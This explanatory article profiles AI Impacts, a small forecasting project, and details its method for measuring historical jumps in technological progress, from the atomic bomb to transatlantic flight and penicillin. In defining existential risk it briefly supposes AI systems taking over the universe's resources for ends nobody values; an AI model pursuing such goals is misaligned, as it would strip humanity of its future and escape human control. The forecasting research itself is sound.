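# AI Impacts and its research on technological jumps, historical analogies and expert opinion about AI

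## What AI Impacts is and how it works

AI Impacts is a small research project in Berkeley, California, that collects evidence about how advanced artificial intelligence will develop and how it will affect the world. Katja Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, started it in 2014 with Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment. Most of its work is an online reference library of short pages. It also produces a blog, some longer reports, and a repeated survey of AI researchers.

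AI Impacts' About page names researchers, philanthropists and policy-makers as its intended readers and lists six questions the organization wants to answer: when human-level AI will arrive; how fast progress will be around that point, and how much warning people will get; what the economic effects will be; which technical routes to it are plausible; whether such systems will tend to pursue particular goals, and which; and whether anyone can say something meaningful about how choices made now affect the long run. The founders thought public discussion of these questions was fragmented and not very credible, so they set out to organize the considerations, find the disagreements, and gather relevant data.

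In *Why work at AI Impacts?*, Grace (2022) argued that this was a better use of an extra person than most direct work on AI safety. She guessed that ten to a hundred times as much labor went into intervening as into understanding the situation. One of her examples of why understanding matters was the speed of progress. If AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman almost at once, safety researchers need a complete solution beforehand, or an agreement among developers not to set the process off. If it takes weeks, they need contingency plans. If it takes decades, they can build things, watch them fail and fix them, as engineers normally do, while regulators work alongside them. Grace had told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021) that firmer timelines would give other people only about one bit of guidance, and that a clearer picture of how events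 would unfold might be worth more.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. AI Impacts more often uses the term "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. Its speed refers to how long that period lasts, and its continuity to whether progress stays on its earlier trend or jumps above it. People often confuse the two. If AI abilities doubled every month along a steady curve, takeoff would be fast and continuous. Takeoff could also be slow and discontinuous, if a single invention delivered twenty years of progress in an afternoon but the rest took researchers decades. Grace also distinguishes a sudden jump from an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. A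 jump could start such a loop, or it could produce AI that does startling things without one.

A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure of progress, such as the longest bridge span, far above its past trend. AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity in years of past progress gained at once. A jump worth 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one worth at least 100 is large. The project calls a jump robust when a researcher judged it to be a clear break from a well-formed trend rather than noise around an unclear one. The standard example of a discontinuity is the atomic bomb, which the project credited in 2015 with about 6,000 years of earlier progress in the relative effectiveness of explosives. The same invention can be a discontinuity on one measure but not on another.

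A base rate is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. If one technological trend in twenty contained a large jump, one in twenty would be a reasonable first guess for the chance of a large jump in AI. Whatever is unusual about AI would then move the guess up or down.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Grace gave Filan an example of the second kind. In her example, people stay on one planet, a little richer than now, and last until the sun kills them, while AI systems use the rest of the universe for ends that nobody values. Humanity has lost nearly all the value the future could have held, even though it has not gone extinct.

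### From nested lists to a wiki

According to its jobs page, AI Impacts began as an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes through structured arguments and repeated discussion. Grace and Christiano wrote these arguments in WorkFlowy, a program for bulleted lists that can nest to any depth. They put a claim such as "AI is the biggest problem" at the top, the claims that together should persuade a reader of it underneath, and further support under each of those. A reader who rejected the top claim could follow the list down to the exact point of disagreement.

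It was a nice idea but, as Grace told Filan, very annoying to look at. The founders also noticed that people had researched and written down very little about AI risk, even though many decisions depended on it, including their own. So they narrowed the project to AI. They also loosened the format, turning each item in the list into a page with a statement at the top and ordinary prose supporting it.

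The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI that surpasses people, houses AI Impacts. Hsu (2015) reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* that in 2015 the small team offered outsiders $50 to $500 for a good historical example of a technology that improved by a leap. An entry needed only a paragraph and some sources, ideally with a series of measurements over time. A second bounty paid $20 to $100 for an example of someone acting to prevent a risk at least 15 years off. The project then listed two large discontinuities, nuclear weapons and the high-temperature superconductors that physicists began to improve in 1986. Grace (2020) reported in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the search covered 37 trends by April 2020, and apologized in a note to contributors still waiting for their bounties.

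The staff stayed very small for most of this time, apart from summer visitors. In March 2022 there were two full-time people. Stewart and Grace (2022) announced in *December 2022 updates and fundraising* that the project had drawn more than 250 applicants that year and grown to seven people. Rick Korzekwa, a physicist by training, became director, and Grace became lead researcher and kept a veto. Early the next year the team moved every research page to a wiki. AI Impacts (2023) explained in a newsletter that the pages had always worked like a wiki, and that using a real one would make this clearer to readers and make the pages easier to update.

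In October 2023 AI Impacts listed four full-time staff on its wiki: Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Harlan Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger. Grace was not listed, although AI Impacts (2023) noted in its July to October newsletter that she was working on that year's survey with Korzekwa and Stewart.

All four have since left AI Impacts. Stewart moved to MIRI in 2024, according to his biography there, *Harlan Stewart*. Stein-Perlman introduced AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, on April 30, 2024. Heninger was still writing for the AI Impacts blog that July and is now a research manager at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, according to its biography *Jeffrey Heninger*. Korzekwa manages projects at FAR.AI, a safety research group, and its biography of him, *Rick Korzekwa*, mentions that he once led AI Impacts. Only Stewart's biography dates the move,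 and none of the three includes a reason. Grants have kept AI Impacts going, including $546,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn in 2022 and $620,000 over two years from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In December 2022 the team had enough money for five to eight months, and in the autumn of 2023 it was still looking for its 2024 budget. Uncertain funding may have contributed to the departures, though that is a guess.

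It is hard to establish who runs the project now. In February 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can keep control of advanced AI, described its senior researcher Benjamin Weinstein-Raun as also the acting director of AI Impacts. It is unclear when he took over from Korzekwa. By November 29, 2026, the AI Impacts About page listed Grace as the only researcher, with two support staff and no director. Weinstein-Raun was not among the 18 past contributors listed either, but that proves little because the list also omits Elizabeth Santos, who joined as operations lead in 2022.

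### How a narrow page feeds a broad one

AI Impacts has kept the same method through all these changes. It breaks a question that is too large to answer directly into smaller ones, until someone can answer a piece of it by looking things up. Some of the resulting questions are odd. Grace's example to Filan was whether fairly good cotton gins, the machines that separate cotton fiber from seed, existed just before Eli Whitney's famous one. If they did, Whitney's machine was less of a leap than its reputation suggests, which would be one more data point on how often technologies leap.

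Grace justifies studying cotton to learn about AI by arguing that the evidence should fit the claim. If someone argues that AI will be fast because it is already fast, the relevant evidence is about AI. But if they argue that AI will make a huge jump, researchers can check whether technologies in general make huge jumps and whether AI differs from them in some way that matters. There are also many more technologies to learn from outside AI.

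Each page has its conclusion at the top and the support underneath, so a reader can stop after the first lines. Filan described a typical page, about how long mathematicians take to settle conjectures. The title was the question, and the body contained a data set, an estimation method, a graph and the answer. The figures for many of the historical trends are in spreadsheets that any reader can open and rework.

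The staff picked projects from one long spreadsheet of ideas. In one round, everyone scored the ideas on how useful each would be and how well equipped they were to do it, then argued about those where the scores diverged. Grace preferred work that adds a checkable fact, because even readers who disagree with her can use a fact about cotton gins, while her overall opinion helps only those who already trust her judgment. The staff were supposed to start with a rough calculation and return to it only if the answer mattered. Her impression is that university researchers start from a good method and look for questions it can answer, while AI Impacts starts from the question and uses whatever method is available, "which is often a bad method".

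Grace illustrates the whole structure with an example that runs from syphilis to AGI. The question at the bottom is whether penicillin caused any discontinuous change in syphilis trends, which is narrow enough for one researcher to settle from historical records. The answer goes at the top of its own page.

AI Impacts (2015) collects such answers on a higher-level page about discontinuous technological progress in general. The March 2021 version reports ten events that produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century in at least one measure, and 53 that produced smaller or less robust ones.

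At the level above, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the historical record in two steps. The first step estimates how likely a discontinuity would be for any technology, setting aside everything special about AGI. That likelihood is "quite low", because jumps of more than about ten years' progress seem rare. The second step assesses the arguments that AGI is different, which the project found "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

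Penicillin therefore provides weak evidence about AGI, through a base rate. A critic of the final estimate can dispute the syphilis data, deny that medicines and AI belong in the same class, or accept all of the history and defend one of the special arguments about AGI. The nested lists were also meant to let readers locate their disagreements in this way, but this form is easier to read.

The pages in this chain are also not always updated together. The copy of the AGI page on the project's original website still relies on "around five" verified examples and an unfinished investigation, although the page that supports it has been updated to ten large, robust cases and 53 others. A reader who starts at the top, as the format encourages, therefore gets the old evidence. The new count is not enough to tell whether the estimate should change, since a count of jumps means little without knowing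 how many trends the team searched and how it chose them.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the format

Openness is the best thing about this way of working. The project aims to explain each conclusion well enough for a non-expert to check the reasoning. In December 2024, according to the AI Impacts blog, Weinstein-Raun also published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey together with its code. Other people can build on the work too. *Discontinuous Progress*, a document in the forecaster Nuño Sempere's code repository, is an attempt at a project from AI Impacts' public list of research ideas. The British government used AI Impacts' survey data in its 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI. The work is also cheap by research standards. Paying the participants in the 2022 survey, for example, cost around $30,000.

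However, Grace conceded in 2022 that the team usually failed to keep investigations short, and that they tended to grow into clusters of pages before any were published. Many of the trees were also badly incomplete. She had told Filan the year before that the project lacked many of the top-level pages needed to make sense of the lower ones, and that the low-level findings were hard for others to use unless they were working on the large questions themselves. This somewhat weakens the case that the findings can be reused.

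A more serious weakness is that so few people decide whether a set of old records forms a proper trend, which technologies to examine, and whether an argument is compelling. Publishing the reasoning lets outsiders check those decisions but doesn't ensure that anyone does. The team publishes a wiki page when it thinks the page is ready, without the review by referees that a journal article must pass. The staff were also generalists. Grace told Filan that she is not an expert in machine learning, that this was one reason the project leaned toward history, and that similar empirical work by people who knew AI better was "clearly a thing that we are lacking".

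AI Impacts promises to revise its library continuously, but it has lost most of the people who would do that work. Its newsletter for the first quarter of 2023 listed more than twenty pieces of work. Between October 2024 and mid-April 2026, three posts appeared on its blog. In the last of these, from October 2025, Grace wrote that results from the 2024 survey were "coming soon". In January 2026 the wiki still listed the same four full-time staff as in October 2023. In July 2026 the jobs page had one line saying the project was not hiring and another saying it was accepting applications.

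Slips like these do no harm on a staff list, where anyone can spot them, but they are harder to see on a research page because an old conclusion looks the same as a current one. Many of the wiki pages show when they were last revised, and that date is worth checking before relying on the conclusion at the top.

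## How the project measures a jump in technological progress

AI Impacts' search for historical jumps in technological progress depends on one short calculation and many decisions about which numbers to put into it. Several people worked on the search between 2015 and 2019, and their methods varied. In 2019 the team tried to make the methods consistent across the collection, and its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of that December.

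### From a suggestion to a set of data

The team began by collecting about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. These came from the bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, private conversations, and a Google Images search for abrupt graphs. Some people named a particular thing, such as the Burj Khalifa, and others named a whole trend, such as building heights. When the team wrote up its methods, it had yet to start or finish work on around fifty of the suggestions. Because people were looking for jumps, the collection leans toward trends that contain them, so it is limited evidence about technology in general.

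The researchers then looked for something to measure. A new cotton gin might raise the amount of cotton that a worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or change the number of injuries. The researchers preferred measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that was easy to find. They left out measures where a jump would be trivial, such as the rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household discovered which grocery store sold it cheapest.

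Whether the project finds a jump can depend on which measure it uses. The first atomic bombs were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosives when measured by energy per kilogram, but they may not have been ahead at all when measured by energy per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives the cost of making one more atomic bomb in 1946 as about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920 (both in 2014 dollars). The comparison is rough because the price of TNT covers only the explosive material, while the price of the bomb covers more. The team also found too few earlier prices to calculate a jump.

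Once they had a measure, the researchers searched online for data until they thought they had most of what was readily available, or at least had covered the periods that mattered for a possible jump. They recorded the best figure they were confident of. If a machine in 1909 managed between 10 and 12 units, they recorded 10. If they knew only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it 2015. Both choices make the jump at that point look smaller. But a low figure for 1909 also makes the next advance look bigger, so they sometimes noted where the higher figure would make a difference.

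### The calculation

For each new point in a series, the researchers define a rate of past progress. They work out how many years of progress at that rate the new point represents, and then subtract the years that actually passed since the previous point:

size of jump = years of past progress gained − years that passed

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example in which a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a jump of 95 years, which is a moderate discontinuity, just short of a large one.

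This example assumes linear growth, in which a measure gains the same amount each year. In exponential growth it multiplies by the same factor each year, so the researchers have to compare ratios instead of differences, and logarithms do this. Suppose the past trend ran from a value A to a value B over T years, and a new value C arrives n years after B. Then:

- if growth is linear, size of jump = T × (C − B) / (B − A) − n
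- if growth is exponential, size of jump = T × ln(C / B) / ln(B / A) − n

Here ln is the natural logarithm, although any base gives the same answer. Suppose the record of 600 units had been growing by a third of one percent a year, which at that level is also two units a year. Going from 600 to 800 would then take about 86 years. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 81 years instead of 95, because exponential growth would have sped up.

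The project measures jumps in years of progress, so a 50 percent improvement is worth about 290 years in a field that doubles its performance every 500 years, but just over one year in a field that doubles every two years. A fast-moving technology therefore needs a much larger improvement to reach the hundred-year mark. Measuring in years suits the project's purpose if the worry is how early something arrives compared with when people expected it, but less well if the worry is how much the world changes in one step.

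### Choosing the past trend

The size of a jump is easy to calculate once the researchers have decided what the past trend was. They reconsider the trend at each point, using only what had happened by then, and rely on their own judgment of what fits.

AI Impacts treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and generally doesn't search for curves that fit better. It usually calls a trend linear if it doesn't curve upward, and leans toward exponential in ambiguous cases. This is cautious because an exponential curve through two past points always climbs faster afterward than a straight line through them, so it always gives a smaller jump.

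Sometimes neither shape fits well. The *Great Eastern*, a giant passenger steamship, launched in 1858. *Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) puts it 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage based on the Royal Navy's largest ships. But a hyperbola fits those naval ships better, and it rises to infinity in about 1869. The curve reaches every possible size by then, so no ship from 1858 can be more than 11 years ahead of it, and the *Great Eastern* is 11 years ahead. This is a poor reason to dismiss the ship, because ships never became infinitely large and nobody built a longer one for about forty years. The hyperbola is a better objection to the eleven smaller jumps in naval tonnage, which also disappear when measured against it. Several of them came long before 1869, when the curve was much less steep.

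The researchers must also decide how far back to look. If one advance is surprisingly large, they keep using the old rate, since that advance may have been a fluke. After two in a row, they accept that progress has sped up, and they start a new trend at the third point.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* contains a good example. By the nineteenth century the tallest medieval spires were gone, so the tallest freestanding structure still standing was shorter than the all-time record. St. Nikolai in Hamburg reached 147.3 meters in 1874 and Rouen Cathedral reached 151 meters in 1876, each more than 200 years ahead of the old trend. The researchers then switched to a faster trend, which starts in 1874 and rises 2.2 meters a year to the Washington Monument's 169.3 meters in 1884. Five years later the Eiffel Tower added 130.7 meters, which would have taken 59 years at that rate.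 Subtracting the five years that had passed gives a jump of 54 years.

The cathedrals don't appear in the series for the tallest structure ever built, because taller structures had existed before them. The past rate in that series is an average over nearly twelve thousand years, little more than a centimeter a year, and against it the same tower is about 10,000 years ahead. Both numbers follow from the rules, but the larger one alone would give a misleading picture of nineteenth-century engineering.

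Dividing a trend can also create jumps. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, no vehicle is more than ten years ahead of a single straight line through all the records. When the researchers divide the records into several straight lines, four jet-powered vehicles are 12, 13, 25 and 13 years ahead. Just before a jet-propelled car broke the record in 1964, speeds had been rising by only 1.8 miles per hour a year, and any big advance looks early against so slow a trend. Over the next year or so, speeds rose by 164 miles per hour a year. A change of pace may describe this history better than a series of jumps does.

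After choosing a period, the researchers calculate the average rate between its first and last points instead of fitting a line through all of them. They consider this a reasonable estimate because they have already checked that the period forms a trend. With this method, the points in between have no effect on the rate, and an error in either end point directly changes it.

### What the choice does to the atomic bomb

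Explosives show how large these effects can be. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. By Grace's rounded figures, this rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945. The two calculations that follow use these figures as an illustration and are not the project's own.

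If growth was exponential, effectiveness doubled twice in a thousand years, or once every 500 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 would take a little over 11 more doublings, or about 5,600 years. If growth was linear, effectiveness rose by 1.5 in a thousand years, or 0.0015 a year. The bomb added about 4,498, which would take about three million years at that rate. The few years since the previous advance make no difference to either answer.

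AI Impacts treats the trend as exponential and reports a jump of about 7,000 years, up from the 6,000 it gave in 2015. The gap between 5,600 and 7,000 comes from rounding. The project's series starts with gunpowder at 0.5 in the year 800 and ends with the explosive hexanitrobenzene at 1.85 in 1942. This gives a doubling time of about 605 years instead of 500, and a jump of about 6,800 years. The differences of 0.15 in one measurement and 142 years in the length of the trend add 1,200 years to the result.

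The series also leaves out many improvements between 800 and 1942. These omissions should have little effect, because only the two ends enter the calculation, and AI Impacts checked that no explosive before the bomb was more effective than hexanitrobenzene. Using a linear trend, or leaving out gunpowder, still gives a jump of more than 3,000 years. The bomb was therefore far ahead of any trend someone could reasonably have drawn, although the exact number of years means very little.

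### What the researchers leave out

The researchers test a point for a jump only if at least two earlier points establish a trend. They skip a point if they think they are missing the records just before it or if its value is too uncertain, but they still use skipped points to work out the trend for later ones. For example, AI Impacts ignores the apparent 12-year jump at the Bent Pyramid in Egypt because sources disagree by about five years over when it became the tallest structure.

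AI Impacts can sometimes measure a jump without complete data. It had no full record of the world's largest ships to compare with the *Great Eastern*, so it used the trend in the Royal Navy's largest ships. This was a fair substitute because the world's largest ship can never have been smaller than the navy's largest, and three years before the *Great Eastern* it was only about 4 percent bigger. The world trend therefore can't have risen much faster than the naval trend over that period. If it rose more slowly, the jump would be bigger than the naval trend suggests.

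AI Impacts also excludes the first step up from zero, which it treats as a separate question. It gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of Xootrs in the world presumably went from zero to one. The past rate of progress was zero, so a single scooter represented infinitely many years of progress at that rate. Something like this happens once to every measure that starts at zero, so counting such cases would make jumps universal and reveal nothing about progress that is already under way.

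Catching up after a period of stagnation doesn't count either, because the calculation subtracts the years that passed. If the record had stayed at 600 units for a hundred years before rising to 800, the jump would be 100 years of progress minus the 100 years that passed, or zero. The Washington Monument is a similar case. It beat Lincoln Cathedral's 1311 record by about nine meters, or around 680 years of growth at the slow all-time rate, but 573 years had passed, so the jump was only 106 years. A sudden recovery may still shock people who are used to a century of stagnation, even if the jump is small by this measure.

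### Deciding whether a jump is robust

The calculation gives a number even when the past trend is unclear. If the earlier points are few or scattered, a new point is likely to land well away from any line drawn through them. A researcher therefore decides whether to count each jump of ten years or more as robust.

Grace made these judgments herself for the results she published in 2020. She required a larger jump when the trend was more ambiguous. The Meidum Pyramid, the second of the great Egyptian pyramids to set a height record, was about 1,000 years ahead of the trend, but she did not count it as robust because the Pyramid of Djoser had just made an even larger jump and it was unclear what to expect next.

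More than three quarters of the jumps found by the calculation failed this step. It is also the hardest step for anyone else to repeat, because it has no numerical cutoff. The researchers could have set one by comparing each jump with how far earlier points had strayed from the values forecast for them. Grace's verdict on each jump is public, so readers can dispute any verdict they disagree with.

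One of her observations supports the need for such a filter. Ten of the trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten contained jumps of some kind. The twenty trends that kept a consistent shape were about half as likely to contain one. Some of the jumps in the inconsistent trends may come from fitting a simple curve to a history that doesn't follow it. Real jumps could also have caused some of the inconsistency, since a jump can change a trend's apparent shape.

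Grace had corrected enough mistakes in the data to assume that more remained. She expected further checking to change many details, and thought it might add or remove one or two of the ten events she counted as both large and robust. She would have been surprised if that list gained or lost more than three.

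## What 38 historical trends showed

AI Impacts applied this procedure to 38 trends in 21 case studies. It found 88 jumps across 20 of the trends, each worth at least ten years of past progress. Of those jumps, 39 were worth at least a hundred years. Grace judged 20 of the 88 jumps to be robust, and 14 of those were also large.

The 88 jumps came from 63 events, because one event can break records on several measures at once. The 14 jumps that were both robust and large came from ten events. The sizes below are from the project's pages on each trend.

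| Event | Date | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size, by tonnage and by weight | 416 and 407 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of any man-made object | 227 |
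| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers, and of weapons, across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

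The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 14 jumps because the project tracked the tallest structures in three separate series and the pyramid set a record in each. The *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight account for two each. Grace considers the number of events more informative than the number of jumps, since a researcher can define any number of similar measures.

Five more events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the iron-hulled warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), small pellets that scientists shot out of Earth's gravity (1957), and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009). The other 48 events departed from trends that were too unclear for the departures to mean much.

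The list of ten depends on Grace's judgment, as the bridge data show. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* marks five bridges that counted as jumps under the different past trends the researchers tried. Two of these, the Chakzam Bridge of 1430 (2,230 years) and the Great Suspension Bridge of 1834 (403 years), were larger jumps than the George Washington Bridge. Grace left both out because the earlier history of bridge spans is so uneven that only the George Washington Bridge looked clearly out of line to her. Someone who followed the page's marks could reasonably have listed twelve events.

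### How a range threshold produces a jump

Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919. For about eighty years, passenger liners had competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service, and the record had risen in small steps. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified First World War bomber. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the record liner, which AI Impacts measures as a jump of 351 years.

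Planes hadn't suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If the plane could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, which is too little to count as a jump. Grace points out that even this overstates the plane's lead, because it compares a plane's top speed with a liner's average.

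But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic nonstop takes a range of about 1,600 miles. For sixteen years planes improved in speed and range without affecting the transatlantic speed record. The first nonstop crossing then brought all the speed they had gained into the record at once. Another crew had crossed in stages a few weeks earlier, but that took them more than ten days.

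Missiles are an even clearer case, because a ballistic missile's speed determines its range. It coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, and assuming that the crew fires it at the best angle, its range is:

range = 2 × (horizontal speed)² / g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 meters per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles, a missile needs a horizontal speed of about 3,550 meters per second (7,000 knots). The fastest airliner of 1945, the Lockheed Constellation, had crossed at 288 knots. A missile only slightly faster than the planes of its day would have fallen into the sea near its launch site.

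AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the first intercontinental missile would have been less than a hundred years ahead of the trend only if it had traveled at under 2,314 knots. At that speed, it would have come down within 300 kilometers. The Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, probably averaged around 10,000 knots. AI Impacts is unsure of the exact speed, but any missile that could cross the ocean would have been a large jump in speed.

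If rockets had come later, or planes had reached missile speeds first, the record would have risen smoothly. It jumped because rockets were improving faster than planes and could not cross an ocean until they were already much faster. Grace observes that someone following both trends in the 1950s could have predicted the jump. They would have seen rocket speeds climbing steadily toward the point where a rocket could make the crossing.

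The telegraph fits the same pattern. People were already using it on land, but this made no difference to transatlantic messages until a cable crossed the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* notes that such a narrow measure excludes technologies that work only over short distances or on land, such as semaphore towers, which passed signals by line of sight. The researchers expected this exclusion to make jumps more likely.

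The first cable was also slow, taking about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message from the Queen. A fast steamship took about nine days to carry a message of any length, and Grace estimates that a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The jump of 2,085 years therefore applies to short messages, and the project chose a length of 140 characters somewhat arbitrarily. The cable failed within weeks, and the entrepreneur Cyrus Field and his backers took eight years to get another one working, mostly because they lacked money and support.

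A later case study, which isn't one of the 38 trends, looks similar. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) puts Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight about 23 years ahead of the trend set by rocket planes. Unmanned rockets had already gone far higher, but they didn't count towards the record for people until one carried a person. The size of this jump is less certain, because Gagarin's flight was only five years ahead of a forecast based on the two most recent records, both set by the X-15 rocket plane.

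It is hard to say how common such thresholds are. Four of the ten events came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic, and those measures share much of their data. An ocean is an unusually sharp barrier, since a plane that can fly only halfway across can't make the trip. The researchers might have found fewer such jumps if they had studied travel speeds between towns. Grace asked whether the pattern was common and whether this was the right way to think about planes and missiles.

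### New physics and new materials

Nuclear weapons were the first explosives to draw energy from the force that holds atomic nuclei together, which is much stronger than the electromagnetic force that chemical explosives rely on. A kilogram of nuclear fuel therefore holds far more energy than a kilogram of anything chemical, and engineers had no obvious series of intermediate explosives to develop first.

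Grace listed three other things that might have contributed to the jump. A nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. And physicists seem to have recognized the possibility of a nuclear bomb so late that it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. One case isn't enough to tell which of the four possible causes mattered most.

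Superconductors, the second case, are materials that conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. After their discovery in 1911, the highest temperature at which any of them worked rose slowly from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to somewhat under 30. Physicists thought the leading theory set a limit of about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin. This surprised theorists but was not far above a rather uneven trend, so Grace did not count the jump as robust.

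The following year another ceramic from the same family, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the earlier rate of progress at 0.41 kelvin a year, so the gain of 58 kelvin in one year equaled about 140 years of progress at that rate.

Grace was unsure whether discoveries in basic science tend to cause jumps. She glanced at a list of scientific breakthroughs and guessed that the twentieth century had about 70 of similar importance, though probably far fewer that immediately let people do something new. With that many, a few would be associated with jumps by chance. The eight trends that measured basic physical quantities were also not especially prone to jumps. The energy of particle accelerators, for example, rose fairly smoothly.

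New materials may matter as much as new physics. HMS *Warrior*, which was up to 77 years ahead of earlier warships, was one of the first two armored warships with iron hulls. By then, shipbuilders had nearly reached the limits of wood, and the *Mersey*, a 335-foot wooden frigate, was strained by its own length. AI Impacts thinks it plausible that iron removed this limit and allowed an immediate increase in size. But it also found several earlier jumps in naval tonnage without a dramatic change in technology, so iron can't explain them all.

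### Records that depended on demand

Sometimes a record stays low because nobody has a reason to raise it. In 1918 the German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from about 120 kilometers away. The shells had to rise 42.3 kilometers to travel that far, so the army set an altitude record as a side effect of seeking range.

The gun wasn't very good at ordinary military tasks. Its shells carried little explosive, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it could hit only a target the size of a city. The army wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that engineers might have been able to build such a gun for some time, but that it hadn't been worth doing. If so, the altitude record may have reflected changes in what people wanted to shoot into the air more than progress in technology.

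The size of this jump is also a little uncertain. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) includes only one earlier gun, from 1914, and the researchers thought they could have missed others. If guns had improved steadily over the four years after 1914, there would have been several moderate jumps instead of a large one, though each year would still have brought more than fifty years of unexpected progress.

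The *Great Eastern* was larger than demand justified. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough traffic. Its owners put it on the Atlantic route, where its first American venture took in $120,000 of the $700,000 they had expected. The cargo holds were never full. AI Impacts attributes the ship's size to some combination of technical innovation and poor financial decisions.

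*Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere's separate investigation, estimates that the same ship was only about 40 years ahead in length, which is close to the time other ships took to catch up. AI Impacts' figure is much larger because it assumes the earlier, slower pace of growth. Shipbuilding sped up afterward, so the ship seems much less premature looking back from 1900 than it would have to a forecaster in 1857.

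People had a much better reason to build the George Washington Bridge, because the spread of cars had created strong demand for a crossing between New York City and New Jersey. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC*, Ammann's 1924 design had a main span more than twice as long as any earlier suspension bridge's. He also relied on a new and unconfirmed theory that a long deck's weight helps hold it steady, so it needs less stiffening. The span was about 350 times as long as the deck was thick, when a ratio of 60 was more usual. Since the demand and the new theory coincided, it is hard to tell how much either would have achieved alone.

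### Famous inventions that did not register as clear jumps

The team examined penicillin, which might well be the first example someone gives of a technology that changed the world overnight. They looked at syphilis, one of the drug's main early uses, and found no jump of ten years or more in American deaths from the disease between 1916 and 2015, or in the number of cases between 1941 and 2008. Deaths did become much rarer around the time penicillin was introduced, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using it widely.

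From a brief look at the medical literature, the team also concluded that penicillin was not much more effective than the drug it replaced, as long as patients took the full treatment. Penicillin was far less unpleasant, so more patients completed the treatment. The researchers therefore suspected that a jump might appear in the total cost of treatment, including the suffering it caused. They had no figures for this, but treatment had already been improving quickly. Not long before, doctors gave patients mercury or deliberately infected them with malaria. A more thorough investigation might still find a jump in how tolerable the treatment was.

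AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that Whitney's 1793 gin produced a jump of 10 to 25 years in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. Grace did not consider the jump robust, because the early figures are sparse and unreliable. Two obscure improvements in 1747 and 1788 each appear to be jumps of more than a thousand years, but that may only be because records of other early gins are missing.

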